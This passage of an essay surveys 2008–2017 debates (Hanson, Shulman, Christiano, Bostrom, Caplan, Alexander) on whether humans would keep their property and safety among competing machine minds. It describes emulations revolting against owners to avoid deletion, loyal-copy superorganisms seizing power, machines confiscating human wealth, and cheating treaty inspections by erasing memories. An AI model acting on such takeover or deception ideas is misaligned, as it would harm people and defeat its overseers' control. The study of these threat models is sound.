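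He gave no specific reason for doubting that a singleton could work. Some of his examples also conflict with each other, since a person who rewired her brain for permanent bliss and then did nothing would not outcompete anybody. A larger weakness is his comparison with RNA, which cannot plan. A strand that loses the instructions for its coat cannot arrange to get them back once the competition ends.

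### Growing first and living well later

A mind can make such arrangements, and in 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman used this to answer the argument about space. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people, and the Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can launch the same probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start creating good lives when there is nothing left to claim, so they do not have to build anything pleasant along the way.

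A probe has to carry a huge amount of data for navigation and industry anyway, so Shulman guessed that the extra instruction might increase its storage by a billionth and slow it by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is negligible beside the uneven spacing of the stars. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race would end before such a small handicap became decisive. *Space races*, a later study of the fastest way to settle the universe, makes the related point that colonisation by long journeys takes few generations, so it involves less selection than Hanson's model, where short journeys mean many generations.

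A reader objected that the plan would require great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe was a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His reply depends on the machines staying under control, since the Eudaimonians keep their share only if their probes still follow an instruction given billions of years earlier.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and fend off rivals now, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Among agents who plan this well, selection favours patience rather than any particular set of values, just as patient investors end up richer.

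Christiano gave two reasons why history looks different. Animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution has had to rely on immediate drives. People also cannot choose their successors' values, because a child is not a copy of its parent and a foundation gradually comes to resemble the population it hires from. Neither obstacle would remain if people could build successors that planned well and shared their values exactly.

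He also expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, because he thought people's wishes for the very long term resemble their moral views. This does not follow from the argument about patience, which applies equally to patient fanatics. If selection is neutral between patient agents, they keep the shares of wealth they start with. Christiano suspected that altruists with only 1 per cent of resources would still create most of the value, since selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later critique, concludes that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a precise probability on a good future.

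Shulman's and Christiano's reply is strongest when the competition eventually ends. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, moving faster gains nothing more, and great distances may make each owner's territory hard to seize. Competition among emulations in the same city has no such end point. The first to stop and enjoy life starts falling behind again, with no great distance to protect it from rivals.

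Both the reply and Bostrom's remedy require agents who can bind their successors. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could govern distant colonies by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. If this is possible, private groups could preserve their own values in the same way, which would remove most of the reason for his worry about drift. If not, a singleton that spread through space might not stay a singleton for long.

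Postponing the good life also has a drawback. Storing an instruction takes few resources, but an emulation that gives up all pleasure until the competition ends lives as joylessly in the meantime as any growth-maximiser. Shulman's probes raise less concern, because they would consist mostly of fuel, shielding and machinery, with little in them that could suffer.

Patience may therefore preserve good values without helping people alive now. Most of them care mainly about their own near future, and Christiano expected such preferences to end up with little influence. A retiree who spends all her investment returns would fall behind both patient altruists and growth-maximisers in wealth, and would depend on them to respect her property.

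## Whether law would protect people who no longer work: the debate of 2008 to 2013

Most pensioners in rich countries depend for decades on other people respecting their property, and come to no harm. Hanson thought humanity could live this way among machines far more capable than itself. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be several comparable machines for humans to share laws with. Shulman thought that copied minds might have both a motive and the means to take people's property.

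### A country to retire in

In 1994 Hanson argued that groups who share institutions rarely attack one another, partly because the attackers might be attacked next. He also compared emulations to children, who could in principle band together and refuse to repay their student loans or pay for Social Security, the American state pension. In a note he extended the argument to designed AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

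*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) turned this into advice about which machines to want. Hanson had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would choose, and most seemed to want weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easily killed. They also said that if he became a robot himself, he should lose all human privileges. Experts at a workshop were more willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point, which was to prefer law to values.

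Hanson asked readers to imagine being forced to move abroad. He expected them to look for people they liked, employers who wanted their skills, low prices and little danger of robbery, and hardly to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about employers but would otherwise look for the same things. Hanson thought that people would be in the retiree's position once machines were vastly more capable. Their "retirement income" could buy a comfortable if not central place, provided that the machines kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves.

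If machines and people had separate courts, machines could weaken the courts that hear human claims while leaving their own intact. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson therefore repeated his earlier advice to integrate people and machines under institutions that treat them as alike as possible. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a superintelligent system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied that people already live in peace with foreigners who do not share their values, through trade, contracts and treaties. He granted that richer neighbours might outbid people for scarce things such as sea views, and that war and theft still happen, but he thought modest savings and secure property could keep many human descendants alive.

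A reader of the 2009 post pointed out that engineers who can build machines to value obedience to the law can presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another reply, argues that a machine that wants you to have what you enjoy is far better than one that merely trades with you. People who build machines may have some choice about the machines' values, which an emigrant does not have about the people of a foreign country. Hanson's advice is therefore more persuasive for emulations, whose values nobody designs, than for machines whose values their makers can choose.

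### Many powers or one

The fear of being next restrains a power only if others could threaten it. In their exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson mainly about whether there would be several comparable powers. In *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he predicted that once an AI was good enough at improving itself, it would become vastly more capable. He thought this would probably happen quickly, but his argument would still hold if it took two years.

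Elsewhere in the debate he illustrated the choice such a machine would face if its makers had not made it care about people. Sharing technology and trading might be worth 10 units to it, while taking over the universe might be worth 1,000. A law against theft would not change that choice, because nobody else would be strong enough to enforce the law.

Hanson found the speed of the AI's rise the hardest part to believe, because it was far out of line with earlier growth. He remarked that if the rise took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Hanson accepted that if one AI could suddenly take over, and nobody could prevent others from building one, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with an AI whose aims were known and carefully chosen.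 They therefore disagreed much more about how many powers there would be than about whether law could restrain a single one.

Yudkowsky did not find a world of many powers reassuring either. He expected them to waste huge resources on defence and on the race into space that Hanson had modelled. If no machine could leap ahead, he wanted uploads to set up a central constitution controlled by majority vote.

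### Workers who expect eviction

Shulman's objection applies even if there are many powers. On 23 November 2008, in a post that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, summarises, he asked what emulations would do when a slightly better model made them obsolete.

Shulman's example was a workforce of millions of copies of one person, Alice, who learn that Google will soon evict them from their hardware, which would end their lives. They have numbers, ability and perhaps weapons, while the owners of the hardware have legal titles. Other emulations who expect to become obsolete might join them. Shulman concluded that owners would probably lose their capital unless they could reliably make emulations obey even when obedience meant death. But anyone with that much control over emulations could also use them to conquer the world.

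This reverses Hanson's argument from precedent. The Alices already know they are next, and their potential allies expect their turn to come, so the same fear gives both a reason to revolt.

Hanson replied the next day that his scenario did not need unusually obedient minds. Ordinary people in poor societies had accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. Lenders could also take precautions, such as fitting bodies with devices to locate and disable them when repossession was due, introducing new models gradually so that rebels could not agree on a date, or arranging for the owner who pulled the plug to be another copy of the same mind. Or emulations might insist on a guaranteed retirement before accepting a loan, perhaps an endless life in a cheap, slow virtual world.

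Such a guarantee would also help humans, because retired emulations would want courts to honour old claims too. But Hanson thought that cultures that avoided the guarantee and rarely suffered revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. The history he cited also raises a problem for his own case. He used societies that killed their unproductive old people to show that workers might accept eviction, but those societies did not protect people who could no longer work.

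### Copies that can trust one another

In most revolts, the rebels have to overcome their fear of betrayal and death. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of one mind might have little fear of either. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

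Shulman began with productivity. If an emulated accountant works best in the hour after she wakes, her employer can save her in that state, copy her whenever a short task arrives, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. An employer could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Most people would resist such treatment, so employers would gain by finding someone who did not mind it.

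Shulman thought people who would accept being deleted might already exist. Some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, since a copy made the night before would carry on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if her body is destroyed and an identical one is built elsewhere. Once competition among copies has pushed wages down to subsistence, even a modest advantage would let those who accept deletion outbid everyone else for hardware.

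The same methods produce trust. Testers can put a saved mind through staged temptations and inspect its software, and every new copy starts with the motives they found. If each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it, its loyalties have no time to change. Millions of copies could then act together without contracts, courts or police.

Shulman illustrated the military advantage of superorganisms with two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead on captured and rebuilt hardware. Restoring its numbers would take a little over three doublings, or less than four months at one doubling a month.

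The 2010 paper describes the sort of coordination that the Alices would need and a way round the fear of precedent, though it does not discuss seizing human property and Shulman had a better purpose in mind. He suggested that rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology through joint inspection teams. Each side would supply copies with tested loyalties, which would be regularly restored to an earlier state so that they could not carry secrets home. He hoped that such treaties might grow into a singleton that ended Malthusian competition. But rival groups could also agree to divide up everything that humans own and leave one another's property alone, and use joint inspectors to check that each group complied.

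In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains at lower cost. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. He noted that nations share values much less closely than organisms and small teams do, and he expected that keeping values shared would also be costly in large populations of copies. Copies diverge as they learn different jobs, and an employer that replaces them all with one standard version loses what they learned. Even a perfectly loyal family of copies would need property rights to protect it from theft or enslavement by other families, and Hanson thought that applying those rights within the family too would cost little more.

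This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would absorb the whole world. It gives less reason to think humans would be safe, because several large families could conspire against them without sharing one set of values. Hanson showed that the families would want a property system, but that system could exclude humans.

### Rich humans, poor machines

Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, accepted most of Hanson's economics but reached a more cheerful conclusion. They first debated whether incomes must eventually fall. Hanson thought they must, partly because the speed of light limits access to new matter, as Bostrom had also argued. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, and that everyone might preside over a simulated utopia. Readers answered that simulations need computers, so a society must at some point choose between better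 simulations and more minds. In Hanson's scenario, competition would favour more minds.

After a conversation in 2011, Caplan reported near-complete agreement. He wrote on Econlib (2011) that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans would live far better because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", where "Simon" is the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth.

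Caplan wrote that humans would continue to live well above subsistence, while Hanson, in the sentence Caplan quoted, said only that they "might well manage" to. Hanson also counted emulations as human, so he was predicting that most of our descendants would be poor. Caplan added that if robots turned out to have no mental states, mankind could look forward to an extremely bright future.

Neither man explains in his summary why the machines would keep respecting human ownership, and one reader asked how Caplan knew that they would not rebel. Another reader warned that land rents would rise enormously, so people who owned enough land to live on would be safe but tenants would not. Good law would not protect those tenants, because a court that upholds a landowner's title will also evict tenants who can't pay their rent.

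### Mutual need, institutions and force

A single machine can gain by trading with a human who owns shares but produces nothing. An emulated gardener, for example, will tend the human's garden for part of her dividends. But other emulations run the factories that generate those dividends, so if all the emulations together cancelled her shares, they could keep the money without doing the gardening. Trade therefore protects her only as long as the emulations find it hard to act together.

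Shared institutions could protect people who no longer work if confiscation made other owners fear for their own property. Suppose humans hold 1 per cent of all wealth. Taking it would make everyone else about 1 per cent richer, so as a group they would lose if the resulting fear cost them 2 per cent. The gain from confiscation also shrinks with the human share, which somewhat helps Hanson's "marginalized lineage". But a family of copies that owned 1 per cent would double its wealth by taking everything from humans. Protection would then depend on the other owners considering human property worth defending.

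People still make versions of this argument. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system and would not rob or kill people, because doing so would undermine that system. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib argues that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. Both proposals work only if robbing humans would put the AIs' own property or legal rights at risk.

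Force is the least promising protection, because humans would have so little of it. Hanson's disabling devices would help them only while the switch operators, who by then might also be emulations, sided with the owners.

The historical evidence on either side hardly covers a group that produces nothing. The tall people and foreigners in Hanson's examples all work or trade. Pensioners are a closer match, but they have worked in the past, they vote, and younger workers expect to grow old, whereas no emulation would expect to become a biological human. Shulman relied more on biology and the economics of copying than on history.

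One case that neither of them discussed suggests that owners can confiscate some people's property without making their own less secure. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries of England and Wales and took their land. Other landowners still trusted property rights, and many of them bought the monks' estates. The Crown paid pensions to many of the monks, so they lost their wealth but were not left to starve. Machines that had taken everything humans owned might treat them similarly, but that would depend on how much the machines cared about humans, so the machines' values would matter after all.

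## Many machine minds in Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns a single superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, which gains enough of a lead to take over the world. In Chapter 11, Bostrom considers what happens if no machine manages this, bringing together Hanson's economics, Shulman's loyal copies and his own argument about competition. One reason to consider this was the hope that rival machines would keep one another in check, which might avoid the control problem, Bostrom's term for the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers want. Another was that many rivals might emerge without anyone planning it.

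If one machine dominates, the future depends almost entirely on its goals. With several machines, forecasters can also use economics, game theory and evolutionary theory to narrow down what could happen.

### What happened to the horses

Bostrom assumed that digital workers would be cheap and introduced fairly rapidly, with little regulation and secure property. He said in a note that he chose these conditions because they were the easiest to analyze with standard economics, not because they were the most likely or desirable.

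Wages then fall to about what a machine worker costs, as in Hanson's model. Like Leontief, Bostrom compared people to horses. Carriages and ploughs made a horse's work more valuable, but cars and tractors later replaced horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue.

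The number of horses in America later recovered to just under 10 million, because richer Americans could afford to ride for pleasure. People might likewise earn a living from customers who want a human to do the work. A concert audience might want a musician who feels the music, and some religious groups might reject goods made by machines. Bostrom did not know how common such preferences would be, and he pointed out that designers might give a machine the same feelings as a human performer. The recovery also came decades after the collapse, so it did not help the horses that had been sent to meatpackers.

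### Why a small investor could become rich

People, unlike horses, can own capital. By 2014, workers had long received about 70 per cent of the world's income as wages, and owners of capital about 30 per cent. If machines can do all human work and count as capital, the owners' share rises to nearly 100 per cent.

Total income would also grow enormously. If it grew tenfold, every $100 of income in the old economy would become $1,000, and capital's part of it would rise from $30 to nearly $1,000. Someone whose savings had earned $300 a year would then receive about $10,000, provided her share of all capital stayed the same. As Hanson had pointed out, keeping that share could take a great deal of saving.

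None of this helps people who start with nothing. Even in Denmark and Sweden, about 30 per cent of people reported owing more than they owned. Bostrom thought people without wealth might still benefit from pension funds, gifts from the newly rich, or taxes. But many European state pensions have no fund and pay retirees out of current wages, so they could lose their revenue if the jobs disappeared.

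Bostrom calculated that a pension of $90,000 a year for 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, ten times what the world then produced. But world output grew about nineteenfold in the twentieth century. After two more centuries at that pace, the same pension would cost about 3 per cent of output, and machine intelligence might bring that much growth far sooner.

The world could therefore afford to support everyone. Bostrom said much less about whether governments would do so once they no longer needed their citizens' work. He referred to what a "human-run government" could do with its power to tax. In a note, he suggested that people too feeble to defend their own interests could appoint AI trustees to represent them.

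### Who pays for newcomers

Unlimited copying is again a problem for a guaranteed income, and Bostrom now illustrates it with clans. The clans, which could be families, closed communities or states, start with different amounts of property and choose how fast to multiply.

Suppose two clans of 1,000 members each own capital that yields $100 million a year, or $100,000 per member. One clan stays the same size, and the other doubles ten times. If each clan supports its own newcomers, the steady clan still has $100,000 per member, while the growing clan has about $98. If everyone draws on a common pool instead, each person receives about $195. The steady clan then loses nearly all its income, though it has added no members. The growing clan's members get twice what their own capital would have provided, so they can afford to keep multiplying. Human families would need centuries for ten doublings,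 but Bostrom thought software might double in minutes.

Making parents pay therefore protects the steady clan, but the other clan's newcomers start life poor through no choice of their own. Bostrom accepted later in the chapter that guaranteeing a standard of living would require some form of population control.

Readers discussed this dilemma in an online group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on the book in 2014 and 2015. Her post *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18. This would replace a person's lost earning power with capital, but the portfolios would come from a common pool, and a mind that could copy itself could claim another portfolio for each copy. In the comments, a reader noted a similar problem with elections. Most people think that everyone should have a vote, almost everyone may reproduce,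 and nobody should be able to buy an election. A society can hardly keep all three principles once people can buy new voters by paying for copies.

Another reader suggested giving votes and a basic income to each family of copies instead of each individual. A family that multiplied would then have to divide the same allowance among more members. Others asked what would happen to a copy that the rest of its family abused, or one that had changed so much that it wanted to leave. If a copy that left received a new vote and income, families could multiply their claims by splitting up.

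### Machines as property and machines as owners

After treating machines as capital that people own, Bostrom considered the possibility that machines might own property themselves. A person who is both skilled and rich can often earn a higher return than one who is only rich, so machines might increase their wealth faster than humans could. If people had completely solved the control problem, a human could earn just as much by having a machine manage her savings, at no cost and with no conflict of interest. Otherwise, the share of the economy that machines own would approach 100 per cent.

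Bostrom thought that human wealth could grow even if people completely failed to solve the control problem, as long as property rights held. Solving it would still help human owners keep their share.

He doubted that the law would hold long enough, and cited a calculation by Shulman. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than human life, 50 human years contain 50,000 years of digital politics. If the risk of a catastrophic war were 0.01 per cent in each digital year, the chance of avoiding one for all 50,000 would be less than 1 per cent. This assumes that wars become more frequent in proportion to the speed of thought, which may be wrong if they depend on factories and weapons that take as long to build as they do now. But the calculation suggests that institutions that seem very stable to their digital members might not last through one person's retirement.

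Bostrom also considered what would happen if the human population kept growing. Most people might then be idle investors who could barely afford to live. They would not work for tiny wages, because work makes people hungrier, and if an hour's work pays 1 cent but adds 2 cents to the food bill, the worker ends up poorer. People might take drugs to stunt their growth, or survive as barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to pay for a clone.

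Grace thought this was not especially likely. In *Superintelligence 18* she argued that humans would do quite well if they had some investments, did not lose too much property to theft or trickery, and did not multiply too fast. She considered these risks fairly small. She and Bostrom agreed about the economics, but she had more confidence in property rights and in slow human population growth.

### Workers who last a day

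If machines have no more feelings than a steam engine, it does not matter how owners treat them. But machines may greatly outnumber humans, so their welfare could be the most important thing about the outcome if they are conscious.

Bostrom argued that it would make little difference whether machine minds were slaves or free workers. At subsistence, a free worker spends her whole wage on upkeep, while a slave's owner pays for the upkeep directly, so neither the free worker nor the slave has anything left over. If a law raised wages, investors could copy only workers who would willingly hand back the surplus. This assumes a high degree of control, and Bostrom was describing a time when people or machines had presumably perfected the methods for choosing a mind's motives.

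Hanson objected in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* that having a low wage is not like being a slave. Most people in history were poor, but they did not live as slaves did. Poor emulations could also be free of pain, hunger and sickness, and live in surroundings that people today would find luxurious. He was right that slavery is more than having no spare money, since a slave cannot refuse an order or leave. But the freedom to leave is worth little to a worker whom investors chose because she would never want to leave.

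Employers would also delete workers often, for much the same reasons that Shulman had given. Bostrom pointed out that this would suit some jobs better than others. A shop assistant may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but a writer could not produce a book if she forgot each day's work overnight. Firms might train a few workers for years and then make millions of copies of the best each day. Every copy would remember finishing top of the class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech, and would not be very troubled by its deletion that evening.

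An emulation's life might be pleasant or terrible. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thought this was a poor guide to how emulations would feel. Employers could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so they would choose whichever mood produced the most work. If that mood was joyful eagerness, the emulation economy might be close to paradise. But the most productive mood might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that one is healthy and successful, a signal that might no longer be useful.

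Bostrom did not claim to know which mood would make machine minds most productive. He wanted somebody to keep the power to step in if life became bad, and perhaps some way for minds to end lives that were worse than death. But the scenario begins with little regulation, so there may be nobody with the authority to do either.

### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom then returned to his 2004 scenario in which minds outsource their own thinking, this time inventing suppliers such as Gauss-Modules, which does arithmetic for other minds. He added that designed AI might soon replace emulations, because millions of copies of the best researchers could work on improving it. Designed minds might lack feelings from the start, since pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a machine.

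At the extreme, a society more advanced than any today might contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom called this "a Disneyland without children". He did not estimate how likely it was, and said that nobody knows which kinds of machine would win such a competition or which kinds of structure are conscious.

Conscious workers could disappear without any machine disobeying its owner, but as long as the owners are human, someone still benefits. Bostrom's Disneyland would be completely empty only if humans also died out, whether because they lost their property or for some other reason. The chapter's earlier discussion of insecure property suggests how this could happen, but Bostrom did not connect it to the disappearance of conscious workers. A world of unconscious machines serving rich humans would be much better than one with no conscious beings at all.

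### How many powers could become one

Bostrom suggested that a world of many powers might not last, because one of them could win a later technological race. For example, the first digital minds might be emulations, which then invent AI that can improve itself. If two rival groups of emulations started only a few days apart, the gap would hardly matter at the speed of human research. But if the leader's researchers could develop the new AI in an hour, the leader would have it for days before its rival did. The lead would matter less if spies could steal the discovery just as quickly. The leader might also be more willing to attack than a human government, because it could restore its dead from backups.

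One organisation might grow until it dominated the others. Large firms and states waste effort on office politics and supervision because their members have different interests. Shulman had argued that superorganisms of loyal copies would avoid this, and Bostrom extended the idea to any group whose members all share one goal. Copying a mind does not guarantee a shared goal, since a selfish man and his copy would each care about himself. Creating such a group requires only a partial solution to the control problem, because its makers must be able to give many minds the same goal but need not be able to choose that goal freely.

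A state that could do this would have a completely loyal army, police force and civil service. Bostrom quoted Shulman's remark that the state might use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime. Rulers with such forces would no longer need human soldiers and officials to cooperate, so the citizens' safety would depend heavily on whom the machines obeyed.

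Rival powers could also form a singleton by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. They would first have to check that nobody was cheating. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader could order her staff to break the treaty in secret and then erase her own memory of the order. Bostrom suggested that states could agree to regular tests of their officials' intentions, ideally before anyone could arrange such a trick.

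If a party could gain so much by cheating that the risk of being caught would not deter it, the parties would need an agency strong enough to overpower any of them. This agency would in effect be a singleton, and its makers would face the control problem again. Bostrom thought they would have a better chance of solving it than people do now, because they might be superintelligent themselves.

The parties might still fail to agree on how to share the gains. Suppose a deal needs everyone's consent, and one machine can make an unbreakable promise. If it promises to reject any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains, the others must choose between 1 per cent and nothing. They could protect themselves by promising first to refuse unfair offers. But if two machines each promise to accept no less than 60 per cent, they can never agree, and they might go to war. Bostrom hoped that a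 shared idea of fairness would prevent this, but did not claim to know that it would.

Even a fair agreement among the powers might leave most people out. The agency would serve whoever had a say in designing it, and people who had already lost their wealth and their governments might have had no say.

### A tenth of the book

The chapter takes up 26 of the book's 260 pages. Bostrom ended it by concluding that a world of many powers, even a stable one, would not guarantee a good outcome. The control problem would remain unsolved, and new coordination problems might make matters worse. He then returned to how to keep a single superintelligence safe. So although parts of the chapter suggest that control might not be enough, he used it mainly to argue that competition is no replacement for control.

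In *Superintelligence 17*, Grace noted that the chapter's length probably did not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important, and named Hanson as perhaps the loudest supporter of the opposite view. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called the book by far the best work on the subject. He did not discuss the chapter, but he cited Hanson's doubt that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that intelligence was just a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so there was no single place to improve it.

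Evidence on AI developers fits Hanson's expectation so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into one index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models typically kept it for about seven weeks. These figures appear to count a company overtaking its own earlier model as a change of lead. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best models that companies do not release for download.

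Many developers can remain competitive despite a four-month gap if AI keeps improving over several years. But if a future system could improve itself dramatically within days, as Bostrom thought possible, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to put one developer permanently ahead of all the others.

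## Competition between firms and states that no longer need people, 2014 to 2017

AI developers, like most firms and many states, race partly because each expects to fall behind if it slows down. Between 2014 and 2017, a psychiatrist, a political scientist and a historian published arguments that together suggest what this kind of competition might do to people whose work is no longer needed. The competitors in these arguments are institutions, unlike the digital minds in Bostrom's selection argument, and the machines these institutions use can follow every order.

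### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog in July 2014. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in the Bible, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander used the name for a kind of trap in which competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so get ahead, so the rest must follow or drop out. In the end, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

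One of his fourteen examples, which he had used before, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, they all earn $700.

Then one farmer switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. Any farmer who does this gains $299, however many of the others are polluting. If they all do it, they earn nothing. A voluntary pact does not solve the problem, because each farmer does best when everyone else signs it and he does not.

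None of the farmers has to be unusually greedy. Alexander made the same point about a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more, but whose rivals would then undercut him. Many of those rivals might also prefer to pay more. Unlike the pollution of the lake, which benefits nobody, low pay in a clothing factory gives shoppers cheaper clothes. What one group loses through competition often goes to another, and people accept the losses more easily when they are also the customers.

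### What has held such traps back

Alexander thought four things explained why life is not already much worse.

People have had resources to spare, so they could spend time on music and philosophy without being ruined by rivals who don't. He compared the present to the period after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it eat well until they multiply. Minds that could copy themselves would use up the surplus quickly.

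Physical limits also make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable. A slave owner who deprives his slaves of food or sleep gets less work out of them. Drugs that replace sleep would weaken this limit, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep removes the owner's reason to keep slaves.

Firms and politicians often succeed by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy, and offer pay and conditions that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander stressed how easily this can fail. If a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition favours the plantations that use it. If a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, the plantation can cut wages. And if a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than people, the plantation no longer has a commercial reason to care about the pickers.

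The fourth restraint is coordination, through laws, professional codes, friendships and religions. A government can, for example, order every fish farm to run a filter. Alexander expected technology to help people organise, but also to produce better propaganda and ways of trading that no government could trace or stop. Rules also need enforcers stronger than those who break them, and he thought nobody could enforce rules on a superintelligent machine.

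A cheap sensor on each farm's outflow would make the filter law much easier to enforce, so technology does not clearly weaken coordination the way a coffee-picking robot weakens the pickers' bargaining position. Alexander's more serious worry, like Bostrom's, was that a country with good laws still has rivals and may have to spend more and more on keeping them out. His remedy was also a singleton, a superintelligence that shared human values and ended the competition for good. He briefly considered monarchy, since a king has supposedly already won every competition, but noted that it might produce a Stalin. Kings also have to compete, because they need generals and officials who could replace them.

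### How much decency the lake needs

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish.

This would not be enough to keep the filters running. If a farmer minds other people's losses 5 per cent as much as his own, the $999 that his pollution costs them counts as about $50 to him, while he gains $299 by polluting. He would leave the filter on only if he cared roughly six times as much. But even a little concern for others might be enough to fund enforcement. If every farmer gives $1 a month, they can pay somebody to check the filters, and a fine of $300 removes the gain from switching one off. Everyone then earns $699.

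People do escape some traps like this. Alexander wrote that no scientist or journal had a reason to be the first to adopt stricter methods, such as registering studies in advance and publishing negative results. Hundreds of journals now accept some studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and no government forced them to. But the scientists who pressed for the change had some influence because the journals needed their papers and good opinion, while displaced coffee pickers have much less to offer the plantation.

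### Firms that need no customers

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice.

The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change raises profits. Later, a fund run by another algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories without serving anybody. Pohl meant his robots, which wore out unwanted goods, as a joke, but Alexander's firms have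 a real use for one another's products.

He reduced the idea to two companies. One uses mining robots to produce steel, and the other uses steel to produce mining robots. If a robot mines enough ore for 100 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 50 tonnes to build, the number of robots can double each generation. After ten generations there are 1,024 times as many, and no person has received any steel. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used almost the same pair of companies in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) to argue that an economy might not need people even as consumers.

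An owner could stop this at almost any step. Shareholders who replace the workers and the chief executive can still remove the new program or sell the company. A person who puts money into an automated fund can withdraw it. In the steel example, half of each generation's steel is more than the companies need to keep going, so their owners could sell it and spend the money on themselves. The loop excludes people only if its owners never take anything out of it, or if it has no owners.

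Alexander came to a similar view. He thought people should remain the "stockholders of last resort", since they have to pay for the first company. He saw no reason why they would deliberately pay for a loop that served nobody, though he could think of a few exceptions.

A loop might form by accident. He mentioned two pricing programs that in 2011 raised the price of a book about flies to more than $20 million. One bookseller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other bookseller's program set its price just below the first's. Each program did what its owner intended. The result was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, and someone noticed the price and corrected it. Factories in a loop would use land and electricity that other people wanted, but their owners would also have more reason to check the accounts.

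The owners' wishes might also get lost in a long chain of companies. If each of a hundred layers served 99 per cent of the purpose of the layer above, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would remain. However, an owner disappointed by her dividends can sell her shares without understanding all hundred layers.

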